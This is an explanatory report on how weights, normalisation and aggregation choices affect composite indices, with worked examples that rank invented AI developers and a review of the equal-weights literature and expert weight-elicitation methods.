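# Expert Weights and Small Indicator Sets in Composite Indices, with the Case of AI Indices

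## How a composite indicator is built and where weights enter

A composite indicator, or index, is a single score that combines several indicators, each of which is one measured variable. People use composite indicators to compare countries on qualities that cannot be measured directly, such as competitiveness or sustainability. One of the best known is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published every year since 1990. A 2006 review listed more than 160 composite indicators. There are now AI indices too, some covering countries and others covering companies and their models.

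Most indices are weighted averages. The builder puts the indicators on a common scale, multiplies each one by its stated weight and adds up the results. The weights often come from experts because there is no other source for them. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by the relative prices of goods and services. A sustainability index has no such prices to use. The *State-of-the-art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (2002), by the Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, defines a composite indicator as one whose components share no meaningful unit and have no obvious weights.

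### The steps

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the work into ten steps. In the first four, the builder defines what the index should measure, selects indicators, fills in missing data and examines how the indicators correlate with one another. The fifth step is normalisation, and the sixth is weighting and aggregation. The seventh combines uncertainty analysis, which recomputes the index under many plausible choices to show how much the results vary, with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each choice contributes to that variation. In the last three, the builder traces the scores back to the underlying indicators, compares the index with other measures and decides how to present it.

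Builders formally assign weights at step six, but their choices affect the weighting from step two onward. Leaving an indicator out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and including two indicators that track the same thing gives that thing the sum of their weights. The OECD handbook gives an example from an index of how ready firms are for electronic business, where the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The handbook does not say that the builder should therefore give the pair less weight, since the two might be separate aspects of adoption that each deserve full weight. A high correlation can suggest double counting, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it has occurred.

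Grouping has a similar effect. If an index has one group of five indicators and another of two, and every indicator gets the same weight, the first group has two and a half times the weight of the second, even if nobody intended it. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which are as much a choice as any other weights. Experts may advise on both the indicators and the weights, as an expert group did when the OECD built its Fiscal Advocacy Index by the handbook's steps.

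### Putting indicators on a common scale

Years of schooling and patents per head cannot go into one sum as they are. Normalisation converts them. The two commonest methods are min-max, on the left below, and the z-score, on the right:

$$I_{qc}=\frac{x_{qc}-\min_c(x_q)}{\max_c(x_q)-\min_c(x_q)} \qquad\qquad I_{qc}=\frac{x_{qc}-\bar{x}_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $x_{qc}$ is the raw value of indicator $q$ for country $c$, $\bar{x}_q$ is the average across countries and $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation. Min-max gives the worst country 0 and the best 1. The z-score is the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average.

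The OECD handbook demonstrates min-max scaling and z-scores with data for 23 countries from the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators. The handbook uses the index as a teaching example and warns that it is not a model of good practice. Average schooling in those countries ranged from 7.1 years in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 in the United States. Finland, with 10 years, has a min-max score of (10 − 7.1) / (12 − 7.1), or 0.59. Its z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean, is 0.26.

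The choice between min-max scaling and z-scores changes what a weight does. Min-max scaling stretches every indicator to the same range, so small differences count for more on indicators where countries barely differ. Z-scores leave extreme values far from the mean, so one exceptional result can lift a country's overall score. The Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen thought this could be desirable if the builder wants to reward exceptional performance over a run of average scores. With either method, a stated weight of 0.2 does not determine an indicator's effective importance, which is how much of the variation in the index it accounts for.

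### Adding up, and what makes up for what

The usual way to combine the normalised indicators is the weighted arithmetic mean:

$$CI_c=\sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q I_{qc}, \qquad \sum_{q} w_q = 1, \quad 0\le w_q\le 1$$

$CI_c$ is the score of country $c$, and $w_q$ is the weight on indicator $q$. The formula allows full compensation: a low score on one indicator can always be offset by a high enough score on another, at a constant rate. For example, with weights of 0.35 on capability and 0.30 on safety, a six-point gain on capability exactly offsets a seven-point loss on safety. Weights in a linear index are therefore rates of exchange between indicators, although most of the people who supply them believe they are stating how important each indicator is.

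In an example from the OECD handbook, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. With equal weights, the first country's 21 makes up for its three low scores and both countries have an arithmetic mean of 6, although hardly anyone would call them alike.

The weighted geometric mean multiplies instead of adding:

$$CI_c=\prod_{q=1}^{Q} I_{qc}^{\,w_q}$$

With a geometric mean, the lopsided country gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. High scores can still compensate for low ones, but the lower a score is, the more it takes to offset it. Improving a low score also raises the index more. If the lopsided country raises one of its 1s to a 2, its index goes up by 19 per cent, while a one-point gain on one indicator adds only 4 per cent for the even country. A zero on any indicator makes the whole index zero. Min-max scores include a zero by construction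 and z-scores are often negative, so a builder who wants a geometric mean has to use other scales or shift these above zero.

On real data the difference can be large. With equal weights in both cases, South Korea ranks 5th of 23 on the Technology Achievement Index under the arithmetic mean and 16th under the geometric mean, while Belgium rises from 14th to 9th. In *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, an earlier manual from the same research centre, Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) add that neither mean is suitable if the builder believes that no gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another. In that case they recommend methods that look for a compromise between the goals without letting one offset another.

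Statistical analysis cannot determine which of these is correct, because whether plentiful computing power should make up for thin safety preparation depends on what the index is for.

### Score, ranking and direction

An index produces scores, a ranking, and the direction in which each score moves over time. Any of these results can stay the same while another changes, so calling an index "robust" means little without saying which result is robust.

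Almost any change of weights shifts the scores. Rankings change less easily, because two items trade places only if the new weights close the gap between them. Nardo and colleagues write that top performers seldom become bad ones when weights change, but that a move from second to fourth is not uncommon even in well-constructed indices. They present this as general experience and give no count. If one item scores higher than another on every indicator, no set of positive weights in a linear index can reverse their order. Likewise, if every indicator improves, so does the index.

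When indicators move in opposite directions, the unit of measurement can determine whether the index rises or falls. The OECD handbook gives the example of a temperature and humidity index for two imaginary countries, normalised by dividing each value by the leading country's. Country A's temperature rises from 35 to 35.9 degrees Celsius and its humidity falls from 75 to 70 per cent. With the same weights, its index rises over the year if temperature is measured in Celsius (from 0.94872 to 0.94875) but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit (from 0.96478 to 0.96452). The changes are tiny, so the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is. Min-max and z-score normalisation avoid this problem because the subtraction and division in them cancel any change of unit. With min-max, however, a country's score can change even when its own data do not, if the best or worst value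 changes from year to year.

To say how much a ranking has changed, one needs a measure. Spearman's rank correlation starts from the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* calls a pair of items concordant if both rankings put them in the same order and discordant if the rankings put them in opposite orders. In this report, Kendall distance is the share of pairs that are discordant, from 0 to 1. Some writers use the number of discordant pairs instead. For example, Tralie's *The Kendall Tau Distance between Two Rankings, And Kemeny-Optimal Rank Aggregation* compares two orderings of five items and finds 7 discordant pairs out of 10, a share of 0.7. Kendall's tau, the related correlation,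 is 1 minus twice the share.

Four items ranked P, Q, R, S form six pairs. If new weights change the order to Q, P, S, R, two pairs flip (P with Q, and R with S), so the Kendall distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Each item moves one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's correlation is 0.6. If the new order is Q, R, P, S instead, two pairs still flip (P with Q, and P with R), and the Kendall distance is still 0.33. But the squared differences now sum to 6 and Spearman's correlation drops to 0.4, because squaring makes P's two-place fall count four times as much as a one-place move. Both measures are valid, but Kendall distance is easier to interpret because it is the chance that a pair picked at random has changed order.

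### An invented example

Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, have scores on three indicators, all already on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Capability | Compute | Safety readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 90 |

An expert panel assigns weights of 0.35 to capability, 0.35 to compute and 0.30 to safety readiness. A's score is then 0.35 × 90 + 0.35 × 85 + 0.30 × 30 = 70.25. B scores 68.75 and C scores 60.25. The table below shows these scores under other weights.

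| Weights (capability, compute, safety) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 70.25 | 68.75 | 60.25 | A, B, C |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 71 | 68 | 61 | A, B, C |
| one third each | 68.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 | A and B tie, then C |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 64.5 | B, then A and C tie |
| 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 66.8 | B and C tie, then A |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 58.75 | 66.25 | 68.75 | C, B, A |

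In the second row, a panel has moved 0.15 of weight from compute to capability. This is a large change in weight, but every score moves by only 0.75 points because each developer's capability and compute scores are just five points apart. Moving 0.15 from capability to compute instead (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) ties A and B at 69.5, and any further shift towards compute puts B ahead.

Safety readiness is different because the developers rank in the opposite order on that indicator. If its weight is $s$ and the other indicators share the rest equally, the scores are 87.5 − 57.5$s$ for A, 72.5 − 12.5$s$ for B and 47.5 + 42.5$s$ for C. A and B tie when $s$ is one third, A and C tie at 0.40, and B and C tie at about 0.455. Above that the order is fully reversed. As $s$ passes each tie, two neighbours swap places, and the Kendall distance from the panel's ranking rises from 0 to 1/3, then 2/3, then 1.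 (The distance always equals the smallest number of such swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, divided by the number of pairs. The mathematics wiki nLab's *Kendall tau distance* defines it as the number of swaps, without the division.) With only three items the distance has no values in between, so a swap between two closely scored items can change it by a third.

The first of those ties occurs at a safety weight of 0.333, where all three weights are equal. A leads B at 0.30, so raising the weight by about 0.03 removes A's lead, and few panels would claim to know a weight that precisely.

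The ranking also depends on how the indicators are aggregated and rescaled. With the panel's weights and a geometric mean, B comes first with 68.5, against 63.4 for A and 57.5 for C, because the geometric mean penalizes A's 30 on safety readiness more than the arithmetic mean does. With the arithmetic mean and min-max rescaling, A and B tie at a safety weight of about 0.43 instead of one third. Safety readiness had the widest spread of the three indicators, which gave it extra influence until rescaling made their ranges equal.

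The choice of weights can also determine whether an index rises or falls over time. If B's capability rises from 70 to 76 next year while its safety readiness falls from 60 to 54, its index rises by 0.3 under the panel's weights, stays the same under equal weights, and falls by 1.5 when safety readiness has half the weight.

A real index has more items and more indicators, and whether it behaves like the second row of the table or the last depends on its data. How much trust its results deserve depends on whether they change with the choice among reasonable weights, and whether fewer indicators would have given the same results.

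## The view that the choice of weights hardly matters

When the panel in the invented example moved 0.15 of weight from compute to capability, the ranking of the three developers stayed the same, because those that scored well on one also scored well on the other. Several statisticians and psychologists have argued that most weighted sums behave this way. They say that if the indicators are positively correlated, any reasonable set of positive weights gives nearly the same index, so a builder could use equal weights instead of spending months collecting weights from experts.

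The argument starts with a theorem about mental tests that Wilks (1938) published in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable*. As Wainer (1976) summarises it in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, virtually any combination of variables yields the same prediction if there are enough of them and they are intercorrelated.

### Why two weighted sums agree

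Suppose the builder has turned every indicator into a z-score, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write $z_i$ for an item's score on indicator $i$, $w$ and $v$ for two competing sets of weights, and $R$ for the table of correlations $r_{ij}$ between indicators. The two indices are

$$A=\sum_i w_i z_i = w'z, \qquad B=\sum_j v_j z_j = v'z$$

Multiplying $A$ by $B$ gives one term for every pair of indicators. With z-scores, the average of $z_i z_j$ across items is just the correlation $r_{ij}$, so the covariance of the two indices is $\sum_i\sum_j w_i v_j r_{ij}$, or $w'Rv$ in matrix notation. By the same reasoning, the variance of $A$ is $w'Rw$ and the variance of $B$ is $v'Rv$. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

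$$\operatorname{corr}(A,B)=\frac{w'Rv}{\sqrt{w'Rw\cdot v'Rv}}$$

The formula uses only the weights and the correlations among the indicators, so it holds for any linear index of z-scores, whether or not the index predicts anything.

Take eight indicators. One panel gives each of them a weight of 0.125. Another gives four of them 0.20 each and the other four 0.05 each, a ratio of four to one. If every pair of indicators has the same correlation $r$ and each set of weights sums to 1, the covariance simplifies to

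$$w'Rv=(1-r)\sum_i w_i v_i + r$$

The term $r$ is the same for any weights, so the weights matter only through the other term. With $r$ = 0.6, $w'Rv$ and $w'Rw$ both equal 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 = 0.65, and $v'Rv$ equals 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.6 = 0.668. The correlation is 0.65 / √(0.65 × 0.668), or 0.986. If the indicators were uncorrelated, the correlation would be 0.125 / √(0.125 × 0.17), or 0.857.

Equal weights are a lenient comparison, though, because they lie halfway between the weights of two panels that favour opposite halves of the indicators. The last column below compares two such panels directly.

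| Correlation between every pair of indicators | Equal weights against four of 0.20 and four of 0.05 | Two panels that favour opposite halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.986 | 0.946 |
| 0.3 | 0.962 | 0.850 |
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.471 |

Wilks's theorem also depends on the number of variables, but adding indicators brings the weighted index closer to the equal-weight one only if the indicators correlate with one another. With forty indicators, half of them still weighted four times as heavily as the rest, the correlation between the two indices rises to 0.997 when every pair of indicators correlates at 0.6, but stays at 0.857 when no pair correlates.

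### Predicting an outcome

Wainer asked how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using equal weights instead of the best possible ones, which here are the regression weights that minimise the squared error in predicting some outcome. His theorem applies to $k$ uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If each gets a weight of 0.5 instead, he put the expected loss at less than $k$/96 of the outcome's variance.

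That figure is too low. The expected loss from each predictor is the average squared gap between its true weight and 0.5. Wainer's integral omits the density of the uniform distribution, and restoring it doubles the loss to $k$/48. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out another problem, which is that the premises can hold for at most three predictors. Each uncorrelated predictor explains a share of the variance equal to its squared weight, and those squares average more than 0.25, so four predictors would explain more than all the variance there is. With three, the corrected loss is about 6 per cent of the outcome's variance, out of the 81 per cent that the best weights would explain. This is still a modest loss, but it's a much narrower result than Wainer took it to be. (He thanked a colleague, Bert Green, for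 comments on the paper and added that Green had warned against so extreme a stance.)

Wainer's other argument has held up better. In practice, forecasters don't know the best weights and have to estimate them from a sample. The estimates then fit some of the sample's noise, and a few outliers can change them a lot. Equal weights don't come from the sample, so they avoid both problems when applied to new data.

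The best-known evidence for this view comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes, a psychologist, compared several ways of predicting an outcome from the same few numbers, using five studies that he and Bernard Corrigan had summarised in 1974. One way was to ask human judges. In another, Dawes and Corrigan decided in advance whether each variable should count for or against the outcome, then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times per study. Dawes had already reported the success of random weights in a 1972 bulletin, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome.

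| What the study predicted | Judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new data | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
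| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time. They also did better than fitted weights on new data in every study that allowed the comparison except the psychiatric one, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal ones. The Oregon study of faculty ratings had 111 students and three predictors (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college), and only half of the students were used to fit the weights. The admissions committee's .19 is less reliable than the other figures because a change of rating scale left only 23 students for that comparison.

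Dawes explained the results by a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy changes little as the weights move away from their best values. He credited Wilks with the observation that different weighted sums of the same variables correlate highly, and gave the example that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80 even if X and Y are uncorrelated. The choice among positive weights still made a difference in predicting grades, though a smaller one than replacing the judges with a formula. In his table, the average random model's correlation of .51 corresponds to 26 per cent of the variance, while equal weights explained 36 per cent.

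### Combining forecasts

Economists found something similar when they began to average forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, date the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made the idea popular and worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts. For any number of forecasts, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

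$$w^{*}=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances of the forecast errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The formula gives more weight to accurate forecasts and takes account of overlap between them, so it ought to do better than a simple average. When forecasters estimate $\Sigma$ from past errors, it often does worse. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. They had found, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts, that the best schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. In the M4 forecasting competition, Wang and colleagues report, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. In a study by Genre and colleagues of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few methods did better than the simple average.

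A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.6, which gives a combined error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. Knowing the error variances exactly therefore reduces the combined variance by 4 per cent, and an estimated weight that typically misses 0.6 by more than 0.1 does worse than equal weights. When equal weights are already the best, estimation can only make the forecast worse. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) sets out that case, following a 2009 paper by Smith and Wallis that attributed the puzzle to estimation error. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), estimated weights can be so noisy that they end up further from the best weights than equal weights are. The paper also mentions structural breaks as a contributing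 cause, since weights that suited the past may not suit the future if the economy changes.

Elliott and Liao (2025) observe in *Combining Forecasts* that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offered little gain in the first place. They therefore asked how large that gain could be in realistic conditions. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), they found that it can be small even before accounting for estimation error.

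In recent tests, equal weights have been hard to beat, but some other methods have beaten them. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to combine two standard kinds of time-series model. The network had at most a narrow lead over their equal-weight average, winning in roughly 49 to 59 per cent of cases depending on the dataset. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) found that equal weights did worse than most of the fitted combinations in forecasts of the season's first hard freeze. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, start from the simple average, allow limited departures from it, and report significant gains in macroeconomic forecasting.

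Only part of this carries over to composite indicators. Forecasters eventually see what they were forecasting, and Dawes could check each set of weights against grades, diagnoses or faculty ratings. Most composite indicators have no such outcome. No later measurement will show how sustainable a country was, or how ready a company was for an accident that didn't happen. Dawes did consider outcomes that nobody can measure, such as the "professional self-actualization" that an admissions committee would like to predict in its students. He thought the committee could still add up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, because it knew which direction each one pointed. But he was assuming that there was something definite to predict, however hard to measure. The weights in many indices instead express how much of one good thing should make up for a lack of another. Such weights have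 no true value to be close to, so the argument from estimation error doesn't apply to them. Wilks's result still applies, because it doesn't require an outcome.

### When the agreement fails

Wainer required that higher values of every variable be better, with signs reversed where necessary, and that the variables correlate positively with one another. Dawes added that the forecaster must standardise the variables first. Extreme weights can also make a large difference. If eight indicators all correlate at 0.6 with one another, an index that puts all its weight on one of them has a correlation of only 0.81 with the equal-weight index. The correlation falls to 0.35 if the indicators are uncorrelated.

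Rozeboom showed that positive correlations and moderate weights are still not enough. His approximation for the squared correlation between a weighted index and an equal-weight one is

$$\rho^2\approx\frac{1}{1+c^2(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and $\alpha$ is the alpha coefficient, a measure of internal consistency that rises with the number of indicators and their average correlation. For the four-to-one weights above, $c$ is 0.6. With every correlation at 0.6, $\alpha$ is 0.923 and the formula again gives 0.986. The formula is reliable when one common factor dominates the indicators, but it can be badly wrong if the weights happen to align with a second strong factor.

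Suppose the eight indicators form two groups of four, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. If two of the four heavy weights fall in each group, the weighted index correlates with the equal-weight index at 0.98. If all four fall in one group, that correlation is 0.89, and the indices of two panels that favour opposite groups correlate at only 0.57, even though all the indicators are positively correlated and the weights are no more uneven than before. If indicators in different groups instead correlate at −0.3, the opposed panels' indices correlate at 0.05, so their rankings are practically unrelated. Whether a real index, such as one of national AI capacity, behaves like one factor or like two opposed groups depends on its data.

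McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that negative correlations between attributes are normal when a decision requires weights. People don't need weights to reject an option that is worse than another on every attribute. Each remaining option is better than the others in some ways and worse in others, so the attributes correlate negatively among these options even if they correlate positively in the full set. In McClelland's example of graduate admissions, test scores and grades correlate positively across all applicants, but the hard decisions are between applicants with high scores and low grades and applicants with low scores and high grades.

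He worked out the consequences for two attributes. If they are uncorrelated and one should have three times the weight of the other, the equal-weight evaluation still correlates at .89 with the true one. At five to one, the correlation is .83. But for options spread along a moderately curved trade-off, he found a correlation of −.93 between the attributes, and equal weights then explain only 12.4 per cent of the variance in evaluations made with true weights of .75 and .25. At that correlation, if the more important attribute should have more than .58 of the weight, ignoring the other attribute gives a closer match to the true evaluation than weighting them equally. The figures depend on the shape of curve he chose, and he advised people to compute the correlation in their own data.

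One of Dawes's own success stories is a case of this kind. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new handgun bullet, and policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested equal weights, and the city adopted the bullet that scored highest. McClelland gives the correlation between stopping power and safety from injury as −.98, so other weights could easily have favoured a different bullet. Dawes noted that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. That rules out a bad choice, but the eight are still not interchangeable for someone who cares more about bystanders than about stopping power. Equal weights helped in Denver because all sides could accept them.

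### Close contests at a correlation of 0.98

Some writers have inferred stable rankings from correlated scores, but the inference doesn't hold for items that are close together. For example, *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) uses Wilks's theorem to argue that someone who selects from the top of a list can ignore the weights, because the rank ordering "remains almost constant".

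Suppose two indices each have a standard deviation of 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.98. An item that scores $a$ on one index will score 0.98$a$ on the other, plus or minus a deviation whose standard deviation is √(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.20. In a ranking of 50 items, neighbours near the middle are only about 0.05 apart, so the typical deviation is four times the gap. If two items are $d$ apart on one index, the chance that the other puts them in the opposite order is

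$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.98\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-0.98^2)}}\right)\approx\Phi(-3.48\,d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap between two items, in standard deviations | Roughly how many places apart, mid-table among 50 | Chance that they swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 19 | 0.02% |

Neighbours in mid-table are almost as likely to change order as to keep it, while items 19 places apart are almost certain to keep theirs. Across all pairs, the expected Kendall distance is arccos(0.98)/π, or 0.064, so about 78 of the 1,225 pairs change order. "Almost constant" is therefore a fair description of a pair picked at random, but not of two items side by side. Real indices aren't exactly normal, so how far their ranks move has to be measured, but any index with closely placed scores has the same problem.

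The gaps between neighbouring items are wider at the top. Among 50 normally distributed items, the leader is on average about 0.4 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, and a lead of that size has about an 8 per cent chance of disappearing. But the top items vary less than the whole field, while the deviations between two indices stay the same size. As a result, indices that correlate at 0.98 over the full range correlate at only about 0.90 within the top tenth.

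## The view that weights are judgements experts should supply

Equal weights do not settle close contests and can fail badly when indicators conflict. Many index builders therefore think that people who know the subject should set the weights, using a procedure that others can inspect.

One argument for this view is that deriving weights from the data can leave an indicator with almost no weight. Dialga and Thi Hang Giang (2017), in *Highlighting Methodological Limitations in the Steps of Composite Indicators Construction*, built a small sustainability index for 15 countries from income per head, income inequality and carbon dioxide emissions per head. They tried principal component analysis, which derives weights from the correlations between indicators. Income received a weight of 0.493, emissions 0.500 and inequality 0.008, because inequality barely correlated with the other two. They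 warn that the method needs more variables and stronger correlations than theirs. Nardo and colleagues object on principle that a correlation does not show how much an indicator matters to the thing being measured, and that the method gives little weight to any indicator that varies independently of the others, which may be the one that adds information.

The other argument for having experts set the weights is that it can help make an index legitimate. Nardo and colleagues write that an index needs a community of peers who accept it as their common standard, and that this acceptance depends on negotiation, however good the science is. Experts can start that negotiation by arguing openly about the weights.

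This leaves open whose priorities should count. A chemist who knows how nitrogen oxides form has no special authority on how much clean air is worth. The Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen bases the choice between citizens and experts on what the indicators measure. Ordinary citizens may have a view on whether cleaner air matters more than a quieter neighbourhood, but few can weigh nitrogen oxides against sulphur dioxide, so the Institute leaves that question to experts.

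### Five ways to ask

**Budget allocation** is the simplest method. Each expert divides a fixed number of points, usually 100, among the indicators, and the builder averages the allocations. If the experts disagree, the builder can show them the results and repeat the exercise until they converge. Suppose three experts weight the indicators for the invented developers A, B and C.

| | Capability | Compute | Safety readiness | Resulting order |
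|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | A, B, C |
| Expert 2 | 40 | 45 | 15 | A, B, C |
| Expert 3 | 15 | 20 | 65 | C, B, A |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 | A, B, C |

The exercise takes minutes, but experts judge how important each indicator is, while a linear index needs rates of exchange between indicators. The exercise also gets harder with more indicators, and Nardo and colleagues put the limit at 10 to 12. The weights of the AGI Readiness Index, a recent forecast index, come from a ten-point version.

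**The analytic hierarchy process**, or AHP, which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s, breaks the task into pairs. For each pair of indicators the expert says which is more important and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (nine times as important). The Institute gives an example with three unnamed indicators. With names added, the expert judges capability three times as important as compute and equal to safety readiness, and safety readiness five times as important as compute. In the order capability, compute, safety readiness, the comparison matrix is

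$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&1\\ 1/3&1&1/5\\ 1&5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the vector $w$ that solves $Mw=\lambda_{\max}w$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. With three indicators, each weight is also the geometric mean of its row divided by the sum of the three geometric means. These means are 1.442, 0.405 and 1.710, so the weights are 0.405 for capability, 0.114 for compute and 0.481 for safety readiness.

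The three judgements do not quite fit together. If capability equals safety readiness and is three times as important as compute, safety readiness should also be three times as important as compute, yet the expert said five. The consistency ratio measures the misfit:

$$CR=\frac{(\lambda_{\max}-n)/(n-1)}{RI}$$

Here $n$ is the number of indicators and $RI$ is the average value of the numerator for matrices filled in at random, about 0.58 when $n$ is 3. Perfectly consistent answers give $\lambda_{\max}=n$ and a ratio of zero. In the example $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3.029 and the ratio is 0.025, well below Saaty's limit of 0.1. An expert who rates the first indicator five times the second, the second twice the third and the third twice the first has a ratio of 0.93, about as inconsistent as random answers. A low ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another, which they can do even if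 the expert has misread the question.

Nardo and colleagues insist that AHP weights are trade-offs, and that many users have mistaken them for measures of importance. But the question they describe is "Which of the two is the more important?", and it doesn't specify amounts of either, so the confusion is hardly the users' fault.

In **swing weighting**, the expert compares rises of specified sizes. The expert imagines a developer with the worst observed score on every indicator, for example 50 for capability, 45 for compute and 30 for safety readiness. The expert then picks the indicator most worth raising to its best observed score, gives that rise 100 rating points and rates the other rises against it. Suppose raising safety readiness from 30 to 90 gets 100, raising capability from 50 to 90 gets 80 and raising compute from 45 to 85 gets 40. Dividing each rating by the total of 220 gives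 weights of 0.455, 0.364 and 0.182 for min-max scores. Safety readiness has the largest weight because its rise covers 60 points, compared with 40 for capability. A one-point rise in capability is still worth more, at 80/40, or 2 rating points, compared with 100/60, or 1.67, for safety readiness.

**The best-worst method** also uses ratios of importance, but fewer of them than AHP. The expert names the most and the least important indicator, compares the most important with all the others, and compares all the others with the least important. A program then looks for the weights that make the largest mismatch as small as possible:

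$$\min_w\ \max_j\left\{\left|\frac{w_B}{w_j}-a_{Bj}\right|,\ \left|\frac{w_j}{w_W}-a_{jW}\right|\right\}$$

where $B$ is the most important indicator, $W$ the least important, and each $a$ is a ratio the expert gave. Say safety readiness is twice as important as capability and six times as important as compute, and capability is three times as important as compute. The ratios fit (2 × 3 = 6) and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert says four instead of three, no weights satisfy all the ratios, and the best compromise is 0.573, 0.337 and 0.091, which misses each ratio by 0.30.

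In **choice experiments**, a form of conjoint analysis, people choose between whole profiles instead of stating weights. The analyst then fits a function that predicts their choices from the indicator values, and an indicator's weight is the rate at which the function rises with that indicator. Suppose respondents split evenly between a developer with 80 for capability and 50 for safety readiness and one with 70 and 65, with everything else equal. Ten points of capability are then worth 15 of safety readiness, so if these are the only two indicators, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. These weights are true trade-offs, but few topics have hundreds of experts to recruit, and Nardo and colleagues note that the method needs a large sample, many choices from each person and an assumed form for the function.

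| Method | Judgements for eight indicators | What the answer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Budget allocation | 8 numbers | Importance |
| AHP | 28 comparisons | Ratios of importance |
| Swing weighting | 8 ratings | Trade-offs over stated ranges |
| Best-worst method | 13 comparisons | Ratios of importance |
| Choice experiment | Many choices by many people | Trade-offs, inferred from choices |

AHP uses 28 comparisons for eight indicators, although seven would be enough to set the weights. The other 21 are deliberately redundant and reduce the effect of any single error, as repeated readings of an instrument do.

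### One panel, two methods

Nardo and colleagues had 20 experts weight the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index by both budget allocation and AHP.

| | Budget allocation | AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Royalties | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Internet | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Technology exports | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Telephones | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Electricity | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Schooling | 0.15 | 0.18 |
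| University enrolment | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Both methods gave the most weight to university enrolment and technology exports, but AHP spread the weights further apart. Its largest weight is more than five times its smallest, compared with three times for budget allocation. Making the AHP weights equal would mean moving about 26 per cent of the total weight, twice as much as for the budget allocation weights.

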